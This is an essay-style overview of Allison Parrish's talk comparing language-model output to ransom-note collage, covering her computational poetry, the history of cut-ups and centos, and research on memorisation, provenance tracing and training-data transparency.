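# Allison Parrish's essay "Language models can only write ransom notes"

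## The essay, its author and its readers

"Language models can only write ransom notes" is an essay by Allison Parrish, an American poet and computer programmer. It is about large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Companies train these models on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next, then use them to generate text. Parrish treats their output as a kind of collage, a work assembled from pieces of existing works. She compares it to the stereotypical ransom note, made from cut-out letters so that nobody can recognise the sender's handwriting.

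The essay is the text of a talk that Parrish gave in February 2024 to the Digital Theory Lab at New York University (NYU). The lab, directed by Leif Weatherby of the German department, is a group of scholars who study the history and theory of the digital with what NYU Humanities' *Digital Theory H-Lab* calls "a particular focus on machine learning and the new AI". Parrish spoke to them as a practitioner who had been writing with programs, and publishing the results, for about seventeen years.

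### Parrish's poetry

Parrish earned a bachelor's degree in linguistics at Berkeley and, in 2008, a master's at NYU's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), which teaches people to make art and other things with new technology. She now teaches there, according to NYU ITP's *Allison Parrish* (2022). Her field is computational poetry, in which a poet chooses a program's rules and source texts and uses the program to compose poems.

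Parrish's best-known work, the Twitter bot @everyword (an account that a program runs), began as a student joke. She told Laia Garcia, in *Twitter Poems from Outer Space*, that she was taking a class on making computers do strange things with text when she heard about a project that was running through every possible black-and-white icon of 32 by 32 pixels. She decided to say every word on Twitter. From 2007 to 2014, the bot posted a word every thirty minutes, working through an alphabetical list of about a hundred thousand. It ended with more than a hundred thousand followers, according to e-flux's *Digging and Sinking and Drifting*, a long critical essay on Parrish's work. The book she made from it in 2015 looks like a dictionary, but instead of definitions it gives the time each word was posted and its number of likes and retweets.

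A bot like that leaves its author almost nothing to say, which was part of its appeal for Parrish. She is trans, and in the book's introduction, which e-flux quotes at length, she recalls that she stopped writing stories because anything heartfelt might give her away. From her teens onward, she wrote "programs that let me speak without having to say anything at all". She adds that procedures and borrowed words often serve writers "whom language leaves behind". So Parrish knew from experience that borrowed words can hide the person who arranges them, years before she compared a machine's output to a ransom note.

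In later works she altered her material more. For *Our Arrival* (2015) she gathered about 5,700 sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Each sentence had a natural object or phenomenon as its subject and mentioned no person. Her program then shuffled their grammatical parts into the diary of an expedition through imaginary places. For *Articulations* (2018) she converted lines of public-domain verse into numbers that describe their sound, then used a program to move from one line to another that sounds similar, producing passages like "digging and sinking and drifting, and writing and thinking". The chapbook *Compasses* uses the same sort of arithmetic to invent words that sound halfway between other words, such as "senticels" and "adtician".

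The easiest of these works to analyze is *The Ephemerides*, a bot that Parrish launched in 2015. For each post, the program picked a random image from OPUS, a NASA database that includes pictures from probes to the outer planets. It then generated a short poem from the language of two old books on Project Gutenberg, R. M. Ballantyne's *The Ocean and Its Wonders* and the astrologer Sepharial's manual *Astrology: How to Make and Read Your Own Horoscope*, and posted the picture and poem together. The bot ran unattended until 2017, when a change to the interface that programs used for posting stopped it.

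Parrish made her decisions before the program produced the poems, rather than writing them line by line. She chose the archive of pictures and the two books, and decided what the program could do with the books' phrases and how much broken grammar to leave in. She told Garcia that she had adjusted the handling of language to make the poems more seamless, but was happy for some glitches to remain. She wanted the poems to produce "vertigo in the face of the infinite".

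In *Turning Poetry into Art*, the critic Joanne McNeil writes that the poems suggest the inner monologue of a spacecraft. She attributes the impression of a single voice to Parrish's authorship, meaning her rules and her care in picking the books. Parrish gives the books more of the credit. She told Garcia that a lot of the feeling comes from the source text, and that the same program run on Charles Dickens and Dr. Seuss would have made very different poems. Either way, a reader who wonders whose words these are can find out, because they come from two books by two known authors, and anyone can download both.

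### Language models, tokens and corpora

Those two books were the corpus of *The Ephemerides*. A corpus is the text someone uses to build a language model or a poetry program. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes and produces, usually a word or part of a word but sometimes a punctuation mark.

It is possible to build a small language model with a pencil. Ben Swift (2026), in *LLMs Unplugged*, describes workshops at the Australian National University in which about 400 people, many of them senior public servants, did just that with children's books. They counted which word follows which, and then wrote new sentences by rolling dice. Take the sentence "The dog saw the cat and the cat ran." If we ignore capitals and treat the full stop as a token, the counts are these:

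| Token | What comes next, and how often |
|---|---|
| the | cat (2), dog (1) |
| dog | saw (1) |
| saw | the (1) |
| cat | and (1), ran (1) |
| and | the (1) |
| ran | full stop (1) |

That table is the entire model. To write with it, you start at "the" and roll a die. A one or a two gives "dog", and anything higher gives "cat". You then look up the new word, roll again if there is a choice, and repeat until you reach the full stop. One time in three, the result is "The cat ran." (2/3 for "cat" times 1/2 for "ran"). One time in twenty-seven, it is "The dog saw the dog saw the cat ran." Nobody wrote that sentence, but every pair of neighbouring words in it comes from the original.

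Swift also has a version for younger pupils, who cut up the printed text with scissors and sort the words into buckets, so the word "collage" describes that model literally.

The method is old. The mathematician Andrey Markov analysed sequences of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913. Between 1948 and 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used tables of letter frequencies to generate imitation English. The last step is still much the same in the models behind ChatGPT. The program assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

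A large language model gets its probabilities from a neural network instead of a table like the one above. That table uses only the previous word, and it gives no chance to a pair of words that never occurred in the corpus. A neural network is, in practice, a huge set of adjustable numbers. During training, the program predicts the next token in passage after passage, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The finished network can take thousands of earlier tokens into account. Because it comes to represent words used in similar ways by similar numbers, it can also give sensible probabilities for a sequence that nobody has written before. Developers then usually train it further on people's preferences among its answers, so its output no longer reflects the corpus alone.

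This makes it harder to trace generated text back to its sources. Each tally in the table comes from a particular spot in the sentence about the dog and the cat, whereas training adjusts a number inside a neural network slightly in response to each of an enormous number of passages.

Swift tells students that their paper model and ChatGPT "work the same way", and reports that many go home convinced that large models are "just" probability, with no reasoning or understanding. The comparison is fair enough as an account of the dice, but the students' conclusion doesn't follow from the exercise. Rolling dice teaches people how a program chooses a token once it has the probabilities, but the calculation that produces those probabilities could have almost any level of complexity.

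### Parrish on large models before the talk

By the time of the 2023 strike by Hollywood's screenwriters, who wanted limits on the use of AI in their work, Parrish was having to explain her use of computation. She told McNeil that she had no wish to take work away from poets. ChatGPT and similar tools, in her description, take the last twenty years of the internet and chew it up, and she compared generating text with them to running an engine on "the methane that comes from decomposing corpses in a graveyard". HOLO published a news item about the comparison, *Allison Parrish Likens Generative AI Use to Powering Engine With Corpses* (2023), on 27 June.

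In the same interview Parrish called large models "inherently conservative" and added: "They encode the past, literally." Parrish's own work also encodes the past, since *The Ephemerides* drew on old books and *Articulations* on out-of-copyright verse, so the difference must lie in how the old text is used. Parrish uses chance to set phrases side by side that no one would normally put together, and hopes for something "that hasn't been seen before". A model that favours the probable next token tends towards familiar combinations instead, and McNeil concludes that it defaults to cliché.

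*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) provides some evidence on that point. It is a study of about 1.1 million poems by language models, across many forms and topics, and its subtitle includes the phrase "creative mode collapse at scale". Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to keep returning to a small part of its possible range. The researchers used plain-English prompts without examples, and never varied the sampling settings, which control how readily a model picks less likely tokens. They note that other settings might change the variety of the vocabulary, and they make no claim about whether the poems are any good. The study therefore supports Parrish's remark as a description of what people get when they ask a chatbot for a poem in the ordinary way, but it is weaker support for the word "inherently".

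Parrish also discusses the corpus in a post among the course notes on ml5.js, a site for people learning to use machine learning in art. She explains there why she uses large pre-trained models only "sparingly" in her poetry. One reason is that "being able to know whose voices I'm speaking with is… actually important". The other is that she wants to understand how the output got its shape.

Neither reason rules out neural networks, and Parrish has used them. For a poem in the magazine Strange Horizons she trained one on a million lines of public-domain poetry from Project Gutenberg. The network, a variational autoencoder, learns to turn each line into a point in an abstract space and to turn points back into lines, and nearby points give similar lines. Her program picks a point at random and decodes it as the opening line. It then draws each later stanza from a wider circle around that point,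 with one more point on the circle every time, so that the poem can stray further and further from where it began. Nobody knows a million lines of verse by heart, but Parrish could search the file and find out where a phrase had come from. (She doesn't think that settles the ethics. Public-domain status, she told McNeil, is only "a good starting point".)

Parrish's complaint would hold even if large models wrote well, because a flawless poem from an undisclosed corpus would still leave her not knowing whose voices were in it. Poets more commonly complain that the models write badly, an objection that weakens as the models improve. Seth Perlow, in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, reports that his poetry friends now concede that the models can write poems on demand, but insist that the verse lacks style or emotion or creativity. *NLP for Social Science #1*, from Incite at Columbia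 University, summarises another talk in which Parrish concluded that for writing poetry, the fidelity of a model's output matters much less than what the model is made of and what a poet can do with it.

### How the essay spread

Parrish published the text of the February 2024 talk on her website, which also has an earlier essay with a similar title, "Language models can only write poetry". One reader credits the essay based on the talk as the inspiration for the *llm ransom note plugin*, a Chrome extension meant to make ChatGPT's answers look like cut-out letters. The plugin's maker had expected it to take a few hours but got stuck on tilting the cut-outs, so the version of 7 March 2024 was unfinished.

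That summer Parrish gave the talk again, to students in an online course she was teaching with Ilona Brand and Yadira Sánchez. School for Poetic Computation's *Human-scale Natural Language Processing* (2024) advertised the course to beginners in programming. The group were to write texts together and work from those instead of existing datasets and models. One of the five weeks covered "extremely small language models". School for Poetic Computation's *Experimental Writing through Human-Scale Natural Language Models* (2024), an account of the course, records that Parrish opened with the talk and quotes its thesis as "all automated text composition is a form of collage".

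The word "all" there covers *The Ephemerides* and the students' own exercises as well as ChatGPT, so calling a text a collage cannot by itself be an accusation.

Each student put about a thousand words of poems, journal entries, love notes and essays into a shared document. They labelled the grammar of hundreds of words by hand, then used the programming language Python to cut up and recombine all the text, partly with word-count models like those described above. When they showed each other the results, people kept recognising bits of their own voice in someone else's poem, so the group could answer the question of "whose voices" by naming people on their video call.

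In the autumn the essay was assigned in an NYU course, *IMNY-UT 224 Introduction to Machine Learning for the Arts*, taught by the programmer Daniel Shiffman. It was paired with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on how much they disclose. Students were to read both and then try prompting a language model without using a ready-made chat window. In one version of the assignment, they were asked how the hidden origin of generated text affected their sense of authorship, and whether "collage" fitted the way they worked. In another, they were asked what questions the readings raised about using language models in their work at ITP.

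Some of the students were more interested in the models than in the ransom note metaphor. In *Assignment 07*, one student moves from the two readings to testing three small models from large technology companies with trick questions. Another student hoped that a model that describes pictures would make funny mistakes, and was a little disappointed when its answers were accurate.

The essay has a modest readership, and most of its readers encountered it in a class, either Parrish's own or another at the university where she teaches. It also reached readers outside the classroom, including a blogger who shared the link and quoted the essay's opening lines below another sentence of Parrish's: "I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats."

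## The argument from collage to ransom note

The talk begins mildly. The blog post *I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats* quotes its opening, in which Parrish proposes to start "with the notion" that a large language model's output is "a kind of collage". Collages hang in museums and on refrigerators, so something has to happen between that opening and the title. The argument can be set out like this:

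1. The output of a large language model is "a kind of collage".
2. So is the output of any other program that writes: "all automated text composition is a form of collage".
3. In some collages, readers can't tell whose words they are reading or who put them together. A ransom note is a collage of this kind.
4. Text from a large language model is always a collage of this kind.
5. So language models can only write ransom notes.

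The first two premises are Parrish's, and the conclusion is her title. The third and fourth premises are a reconstruction. They are roughly the minimum needed for the conclusion to follow, though Parrish may reach it another way. She needs something like them because many collages are harmless. The talk itself included one, a collection of citations that the School for Poetic Computation describes as "collaging the language of poets with the work of academics", and citations tell readers where to look up the words.

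The first premise fits Swift's scissors and buckets better than it fits a neural network, where nobody cuts anything out. It also depends on the size of the pieces. If a single word counts as a piece, every English sentence is a collage, even one written by hand. The word "automated" helps a little, because someone writing a letter picks words to say something, whereas a program picks them according to patterns in a corpus.

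The "only" in the title rests on the fourth premise. Read strictly, it covers language models of every size, so the students' word-count models are counterexamples if they count as language models, because the students knew whose love notes they were cutting up. The claim is much easier to defend if it is about the large models that companies sell, whose users mostly can't find out what is in the corpus. "Only" then describes how companies build and release their models, and a company could make the title false by publishing its corpus. This may be why Shiffman assigned the essay alongside an index of how much AI developers disclose.

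### What a ransom note hides

A ransom note uses other people's words, hides its maker, and makes a threat. Parrish certainly relies on the borrowed words, and the line about poems and threats shows that she has the threat in mind as well. The idea that she also relies on the hidden maker is an inference. Kidnappers, at least in films, cut out printed words to hide who they are, and concealment fits her remark on ml5.js about wanting to know whose voices she is speaking with.

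The comparison is loosest on what each text hides. A ransom note hides who made it, but it is visibly a collage. The typefaces clash, and a detective with enough magazines could find the pages the letters were cut from. A chatbot's user, by contrast, usually knows which company's model produced the answer, but can't see any joins or identify the pieces, if there were any.

Sometimes the maker of a text is also hard to identify. In *The human voice*, Sloan (2026) notes that AI-generated text is creeping into AI companies' own publications, giving them a "smoothness", and that these publications are rarely signed. He asks, "Who wrote this?" He contrasts them with the signed note in which Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finds that note "beautifully human".

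Conceptualisms' *Clouds, Collage & the Aesthetics of Ripping, Mixing, & Burning*, an essay on experimental writing, also connects kidnappers with literary collage, as Parrish does. It says that a kidnapper who pastes together words from magazines "understands how a collage style dissipates authorship", and says the same of the Flarf poets, who made poems out of spam, blogs and Google searches. But the kidnapper wants to hide his own authorship and doesn't care who wrote the magazine article. Gary Sullivan and K. Silem Mohammad, the two Flarf poets the essay names, put their names to their poems, so their collage obscures who wrote the spam.

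Parrish also writes that collages that hide their seams can be "textual versions of deepfakes", which are videos that give a speaker someone else's voice or face. This is a better comparison for a chatbot's prose than a ransom note is, because a deepfake works only if viewers don't notice that it was assembled, whereas a ransom note works even when readers can see that it was pasted together.

### Poems from other people's words

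Writers have long used other people's words in ways that don't seem threatening. The oldest relevant form is the cento, a poem made of lines from other poems. In *Scissors, language, and control*, Price traces a lineage from second-century centos based on Virgil to the tokenizers that split text for today's language models. *A Shifting Surface World*, an essay on David Jhave Johnston's work with neural networks, also counts centos among the ancestors of algorithmic writing.

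A cento depends on readers recognising its sources. In the fourth century, the Roman poet Ausonius assembled a wedding poem from lines and half-lines of Virgil. He put his name to it, with some embarrassment, and explained the rules in a covering letter. The poem ends with an explicit account of the wedding night, and the joke depends on readers knowing how respectable the lines were in Virgil.

Tristan Tzara's 1920 recipe for a Dadaist poem is to cut a newspaper article into single words, shake them in a bag and copy them out in the order they emerge. This makes the article unrecognisable, yet Tzara promises that the poem will resemble the poet, and congratulates the poet on being an original writer. He was mocking the idea of authorship, but the joke only works if someone signs the poem.

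The painter Brion Gysin came upon the cut-up in 1959 and developed it with the novelist William S. Burroughs. Readers have argued ever since about how new it was, and a commenter's doubts on that point prompted HTMLGIANT's *Another way to generate text #7* (2013), which compares it with Tzara's method. The main difference between the two, which are often confused, is what happens after the text is cut. *Experiments in Generating Cut-up texts with Commercial AI* (Mackay and Mackay, 2024) points out that any text editor could shuffle fragments at random, but in a cut-up "it is human craft that decides which combinations are most useful". It quotes the poet Jordan Abel, who cut up Westerns for his book *Injun*. Sometimes he cut without looking, sometimes he rearranged the pieces until they sounded right, and sometimes he wrote them down as they fell.

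The sources of some cut-ups are easier to recognise than others. Burroughs and Gysin identified one passage as coming from *Time* and the *New York Herald Tribune*, and left in broken words such as "USSELDORF" that show where the text was cut. Other cut-ups lack such clues, but Burroughs and Gysin signed their work, and so does Parrish. In *Articulations and Compasses*, Parrish calls both halves of *Articulations* "computational cut-ups".

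Unrecognisable sources are not enough to make a text a ransom note, since poems drawn from Tzara's bag also have them and are not ransom notes. In all three forms, a person signs the result and could say where the words came from, even if readers could never work it out. Someone who signs a poem from ChatGPT cannot say where its words came from. This complaint is narrower than the title suggests, but it survives the comparison with earlier collage better than a general complaint about borrowed words would.

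### A chatbot with scissors

Chatbots can be bad at making collages on request, even if their ordinary output is already a collage. Mackay and Mackay tried to make collages with several systems between March 2023 and May 2024. They gave Sudowrite, a commercial tool for fiction writers, some passages of cut-up prose to continue, and it produced a repetitive story about kidnapping a mayor and then a succession of other people. ChatGPT's first attempts were short, tidy poems that kept using words like "surreal" and "disjointed" but were neither surreal nor disjointed.

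The researchers then had ChatGPT suggest four topics, looked them up on Google News and pasted in the first articles they found. They told the program to split the articles into random phrases and recombine them, but it kept adding its own words. One sentence contained "the sun's power merging with the bugs to feed newly hatched cities", and the researchers found neither "merging with the" nor "to feed" in the articles. A firmer instruction to use only the original words reduced the additions but didn't stop them. The program also couldn't break a word in half as scissors do, and it was hard to get it to repeat words meaninglessly.

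The version released in May 2024 did better. It used a medical article on prostate cancer and a Breitbart opinion piece about the Eurovision Song Contest to produce "gene therapy—biological dogfights in - under the Elsevier user license". The seams are visible in this line, and the mention of Elsevier, a scientific publisher, is a clue to its source.

These few informal trials used models that are now old, and they can't settle whether a chatbot's ordinary prose is a collage. In them, the models smoothed over the joins between pieces of text. That counts against the image of a ransom note's clashing magazine type, but it supports the underlying worry that readers won't notice there was anything to trace.

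### Poetry without a speaker

Parrish had already written about what language models lack in a 2021 essay, "Language models can only write poetry". It draws on the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished three acts involved in speaking. *Doing Things With Words*, an essay that also applies Austin to AI, illustrates them with the sentence "the bull is about to charge". The locutionary act is saying those words with their meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as warning a walker or merely describing a scene. The perlocutionary act is the effect on the listener, such as alarm.

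Parrish concludes that a language model's text lacks illocutionary force. The words have meaning, but nobody is using them to warn, promise or ask anything. *Doing Things With Words* reaches a similar view, and describes such text as "the said without the saying".

It may seem a long way from there to poetry, but Austin himself had put poems in a special category. He wrote that a promise or an order becomes "hollow or void" when it occurs in a poem or when an actor speaks it on stage. When Donne writes "Go and catch a falling star", no reader sets off to do it. If words without their usual force are what poetry consists of, then a model that can produce only such words can produce only poetry. (This is generous to the models and hard on poets, who do sometimes mean what they say.)

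A text's effects on a reader don't depend on whether it has a speaker. A false warning about a bull can make someone climb a fence just as fast whether it comes from a chatbot or a farmer.

### Who makes the threat?

The two titles are hard to reconcile. Threatening someone is an illocutionary act, like warning or promising, so if a model's text has no illocutionary force, the model can't threaten anybody. Sudowrite's story about kidnapping a mayor, for example, didn't put a real mayor in danger. Yet according to the later title, models can write only ransom notes, and a text has to threaten someone to be a ransom note.

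*Truth in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* uses the same image in a way that makes the difficulty plainer. It adapts the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about someone who handles Chinese characters without understanding them. In this version, a prisoner who knows no Chinese pieces together "ransom note" style replies to Chinese messages, and gets food if the reply is intelligible and an electric shock if it isn't. Over time the replies may become coherent, but the prisoner still has no idea what they say. A real kidnapper knows what the note says, whereas the prisoner could paste together a perfectly worded demand for a million yuan while only trying to get food.

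In the line that the blogger quoted, "I would prefer for my poems to not also be threats," the word "also" implies that a text can be both a poem and a threat. The later essay therefore needn't retract the earlier one. It could be adding that the model's forceless poetry comes with a threat from somewhere else. The suggestions that follow about where the threat comes from are interpretations of Parrish's two titles and that one line.

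The kidnapper in the analogy may be the person who uses the text. Words cut from a magazine don't threaten the victim's family until the kidnapper sends them. On this reading, the model supplies words without force, and the user gives them force by sending them to somebody. *Collage is the New Writing* (Buschek, 2024) gives users a similar role. It proposes collage as a principle for designing AI writing tools, with the writer selecting and arranging fragments. This reading makes the two essays consistent, but it doesn't explain the "only" in Parrish's title, because most people who send generated text are not threatening anyone.

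The intention behind a language model's output might also come from the people whose writing went into the corpus. *Mimetic Poet* (2024) describes each output as a "statistical accumulation" of the intentions of the authors in the training data. But accumulating intentions doesn't produce an act. If a thousand people have each promised something different to someone else, blending their words into a sentence doesn't create a promise to you, and the same is true of threats.

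The company that built the model is a more plausible source of the threat, although only in a looser sense of "threat". Parrish already had poets' jobs in mind when she spoke to McNeil. Writers can reasonably see a company as threatening if it takes their words without asking and then sells a machine that competes with them, whatever the machine prints. The threat then comes from what the company is doing, so Parrish can keep her earlier view that the sentences themselves have no force.

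This reading makes the best sense of "my poems", since Parrish would have little reason to worry that a poem of hers might demand money from its reader. She might well worry that using a company's model to write it would lend her name to the company's side of the dispute. Signing the poem or making it better wouldn't help with that.

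## How far generated text can be traced to its sources

Parrish's comparison depends on the premise that a large model's output is a kind of collage, but there is a good technical reason to doubt this. A finished model contains weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, rather than clippings of text. A sentence such as "The meeting went better than anyone expected" usually can't be traced to a single page, because many texts together shaped the weights that produced it.

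AI companies use a version of this argument in court. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), the companies in the current copyright cases say their models hold only "statistical correlations", while the authors suing them say the models are giant copying machines that store and recombine books.

The best reply on Parrish's behalf is that a text can derive from someone's writing without copying any of it. A Finnish translation of *Jane Eyre* shares almost no words with Charlotte Brontë's novel, but it wouldn't exist without her. Likewise, a model with no training text would print gibberish. But this dependence alone doesn't make the output a collage. People also learn to write by reading, and nobody calls a thank-you letter a collage because its author learned English from other people. The word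 "collage" suggests that the output contains pieces of other texts, which researchers can look for.

### Counting the pieces

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of a text someone could put together from snippets already on the web. Their score, the Creativity Index, is higher when less of the text has appeared before.

Their search program, DJ Search, looks for runs of consecutive words in a text that also occur in a collection of about 900 million web documents. Starting from each word in turn, it finds the longest run that occurs in the collection. If words 1 to 8 occur together there, then words 2 to 8 must as well, so the program only has to check whether it can extend that run. For a thousand-word story, this means at most 2,000 lookups instead of about half a million.

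The researchers then choose a minimum length, L. A text's L-uniqueness is the share of its words that lie outside every matching run of at least L words. The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of values of L.

Suppose that the entire web consists of the sentence used earlier to build a paper model, "The dog saw the cat and the cat ran." The text to score is the odd sentence that the dice sometimes produce, "The dog saw the dog saw the cat ran." It has nine words and three matching runs: "the dog saw the" (words 1 to 4), "the dog saw the cat" (words 4 to 8) and "the cat ran" (words 7 to 9). For minimum lengths from three to six, the scores are:

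| Minimum length (L) | Words outside every match | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0 |
| 4 | ran | 1/9 |
| 5 | the first three words, and ran | 4/9 |
| 6 | all nine | 1 |

The total is 14/9, or about 1.56. An exact copy of the original would score 0, and a sentence that shared no three-word run with it would score 4. (The range has to stop somewhere, because every length beyond the longest match adds another 1.)

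The dice sentence is a collage, yet it scores well above zero because the index detects large pieces and misses small ones. A high score therefore rules out a collage of long pieces, but the text could still be a collage of short ones.

Lu and colleagues gave each model the first sentence of a passage from a novel, a poem or a speech, and had it write several paragraphs. They compared the scores with those of texts by human writers, many of them professionals or historical figures. Before scoring the human texts, they removed copies and quotations of them from the web collection, because widely copied work such as Hemingway's would otherwise score zero.

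When the researchers counted only exact matches, the human writers scored 52.2% higher than the models in fiction, 31.1% higher in poetry and 115.3% higher in speeches. When they also counted close paraphrases, the gap in fiction widened to 102.5%. That supports the reply about derivation, because some of the models' sentences had new wording but were close in meaning to existing ones. Further training on people's preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%.

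Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference, and neither did a setting that lets it choose less likely tokens. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* never varied such settings, so these results fill part of that gap. But the figures may not hold for current models, since those tested were GPT-3, the ChatGPT of the time, Llama 2 and others of their generation. Little can be concluded about ordinary people from the comparison either, because their emails are probably less original than Hemingway's writing.

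A bigger problem with using the index to trace sources is that the web collection isn't the corpus of any particular model, so a match shows only that somebody has put those words in that order before. Lu and colleagues suspect that much of the models' apparent creativity belongs to the people who wrote the text on the web. Their results fit that suspicion, but a model could also produce a common phrase because it is common, as people do.

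### Searching a model's own corpus

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so researchers can check the models' output against that data instead of using the web as a stand-in. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answers with all of its training data, which consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

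The tool first finds the longest runs of text in an answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It can do this quickly because the researchers sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the runs that are long or contain unusual words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. It fetches up to ten documents for each run, merges overlapping runs, and ranks the documents by how relevant they seem to the whole exchange. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

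In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the line "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool found in fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo Baggins also shouts that line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan fiction may not be the original source. In another example, the model worked out that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the tool found the same calculation in the training data. Anyone using the standard notation would write nearly the same thing, so the match can't show that the model copied the answer, though it may show where the model learned the method.

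Liu and colleagues themselves warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as citations for it. When they had another language model judge the first document on each list, it rated only 63% of them relevant.

A search that finds no match doesn't prove that a text is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names in it, as a student might to disguise a copied assignment. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than fifteen it did much worse than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name split a matching run of tokens into shorter pieces that many other programs also contained.

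Researchers can also look for the training examples that caused an output, whatever their wording. This comes much closer than word matching to what Parrish wants to know. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to test it for facts. Researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, note which questions it can answer only afterwards, and check whether a tracing method picks out the abstracts that state the answers. But Liu and colleagues say that the classical method for finding influential examples needs too much computation to work on trillions of tokens.

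### Books inside the weights

Sometimes the link to a source is much clearer, because a model can reproduce long stretches of a book. Researchers say a model has "memorised" a passage when its weights encode it in some form. "Extraction" means getting the model to output that passage.

In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least one in a thousand. This threshold is stricter than it may sound, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about one time in 200.

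Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, was the main exception. By this measure it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly half of *The Alchemist*, but less than 1% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. When the researchers then gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page Harry Potter book.

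Someone got *Harry Potter* out of a model's weights, which is a serious problem for the argument that weights aren't clippings. The weights are numbers, but a file of numbers can contain a copy, as a digital photograph of a page does. Whether it contains one depends on what someone can get out of it.

The length of the match also matters. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave an OLMo model passages from 5,000 Wikipedia entries in its training data and from 5,000 entries dated after its training data ended. When they checked only the next ten tokens, the model's output matched 7.5% of the passages from its training data and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been prediction without memorisation. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the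 0.04% turned out to be text that was in the training data.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls a run of fifty tokens, about 37 words, the field's minimum standard, and criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for counting runs of only five words. That paper reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Its researchers had prompted the models with detailed summaries of each excerpt, generated a hundred versions and pooled every five-word match. Cooper gives "two cups on the table" as an example of a phrase a model might produce without having memorised anything.

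Cooper describes a book recovered this way as "a scattered, out-of-order patchwork", which nobody could put in order without owning the book. That sounds like a collage, but the researchers themselves picked out the pieces. The same doubt applies to short matches in the Creativity Index, although Lu and colleagues use them to compare texts rather than to prove memorisation.

Even a long match with a book may not identify the writer, because the book may be quoting someone else. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also tested Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The few passages it could continue were famous quotations in the book, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

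Even a memorised passage may be unlikely to turn up in an answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any of the newer book's own prose. By this test the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Extracting the least likely memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

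All these experiments began with text from the book. They show what is in the weights, but not how often a chatbot recites a novel in response to an unrelated request.

### What companies keep to themselves

Some of the difficulty in tracing generated text comes from how models work. The Allen Institute has published everything, but its own researchers still can't say which documents caused a particular sentence. Parrish faces the same difficulty with her own neural networks. The one she trained on a million lines of verse can produce a line that isn't among them, and searching the training file would then show only that she hadn't copied it.

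The rest of the difficulty comes from companies not saying what text they trained their models on. If a company published its corpus, a poet could find out whether her books were in it, and anyone could check a suspicious passage against it. Parrish would then know whose voices might be in the output, though usually not whose voice is in a given line.

Companies have become less transparent about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition of the index that Shiffman assigned with Parrish's essay. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though part of that fall may reflect a harder test, because the researchers replaced more than half of the criteria and made others stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

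Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports low scores both for how companies acquired their data and for what it contained. Twenty of the criteria deal with data, and many are easy to meet. For each way of acquiring data, for example, a company has to name only its five main sources, so a poet whose books were the sixth would not learn that they had been used.

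Releasing the weights doesn't solve this. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all let people download their models, yet Wan and colleagues gave them an average score of only 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none came with the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. Exceptions elsewhere include OLMo and a Swiss public model whose makers released the weights, data and training code.

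The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Since January 2026, California has required a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics, such as copyrighted material and how the developer got the data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early results vague. OpenAI's statement under the California law lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, so a novelist can't tell from it whether her novel is included. xAI has sued to overturn the California law, arguing among other things that it exposes trade secrets. The company lost an initial ruling in March 2026 and is appealing.

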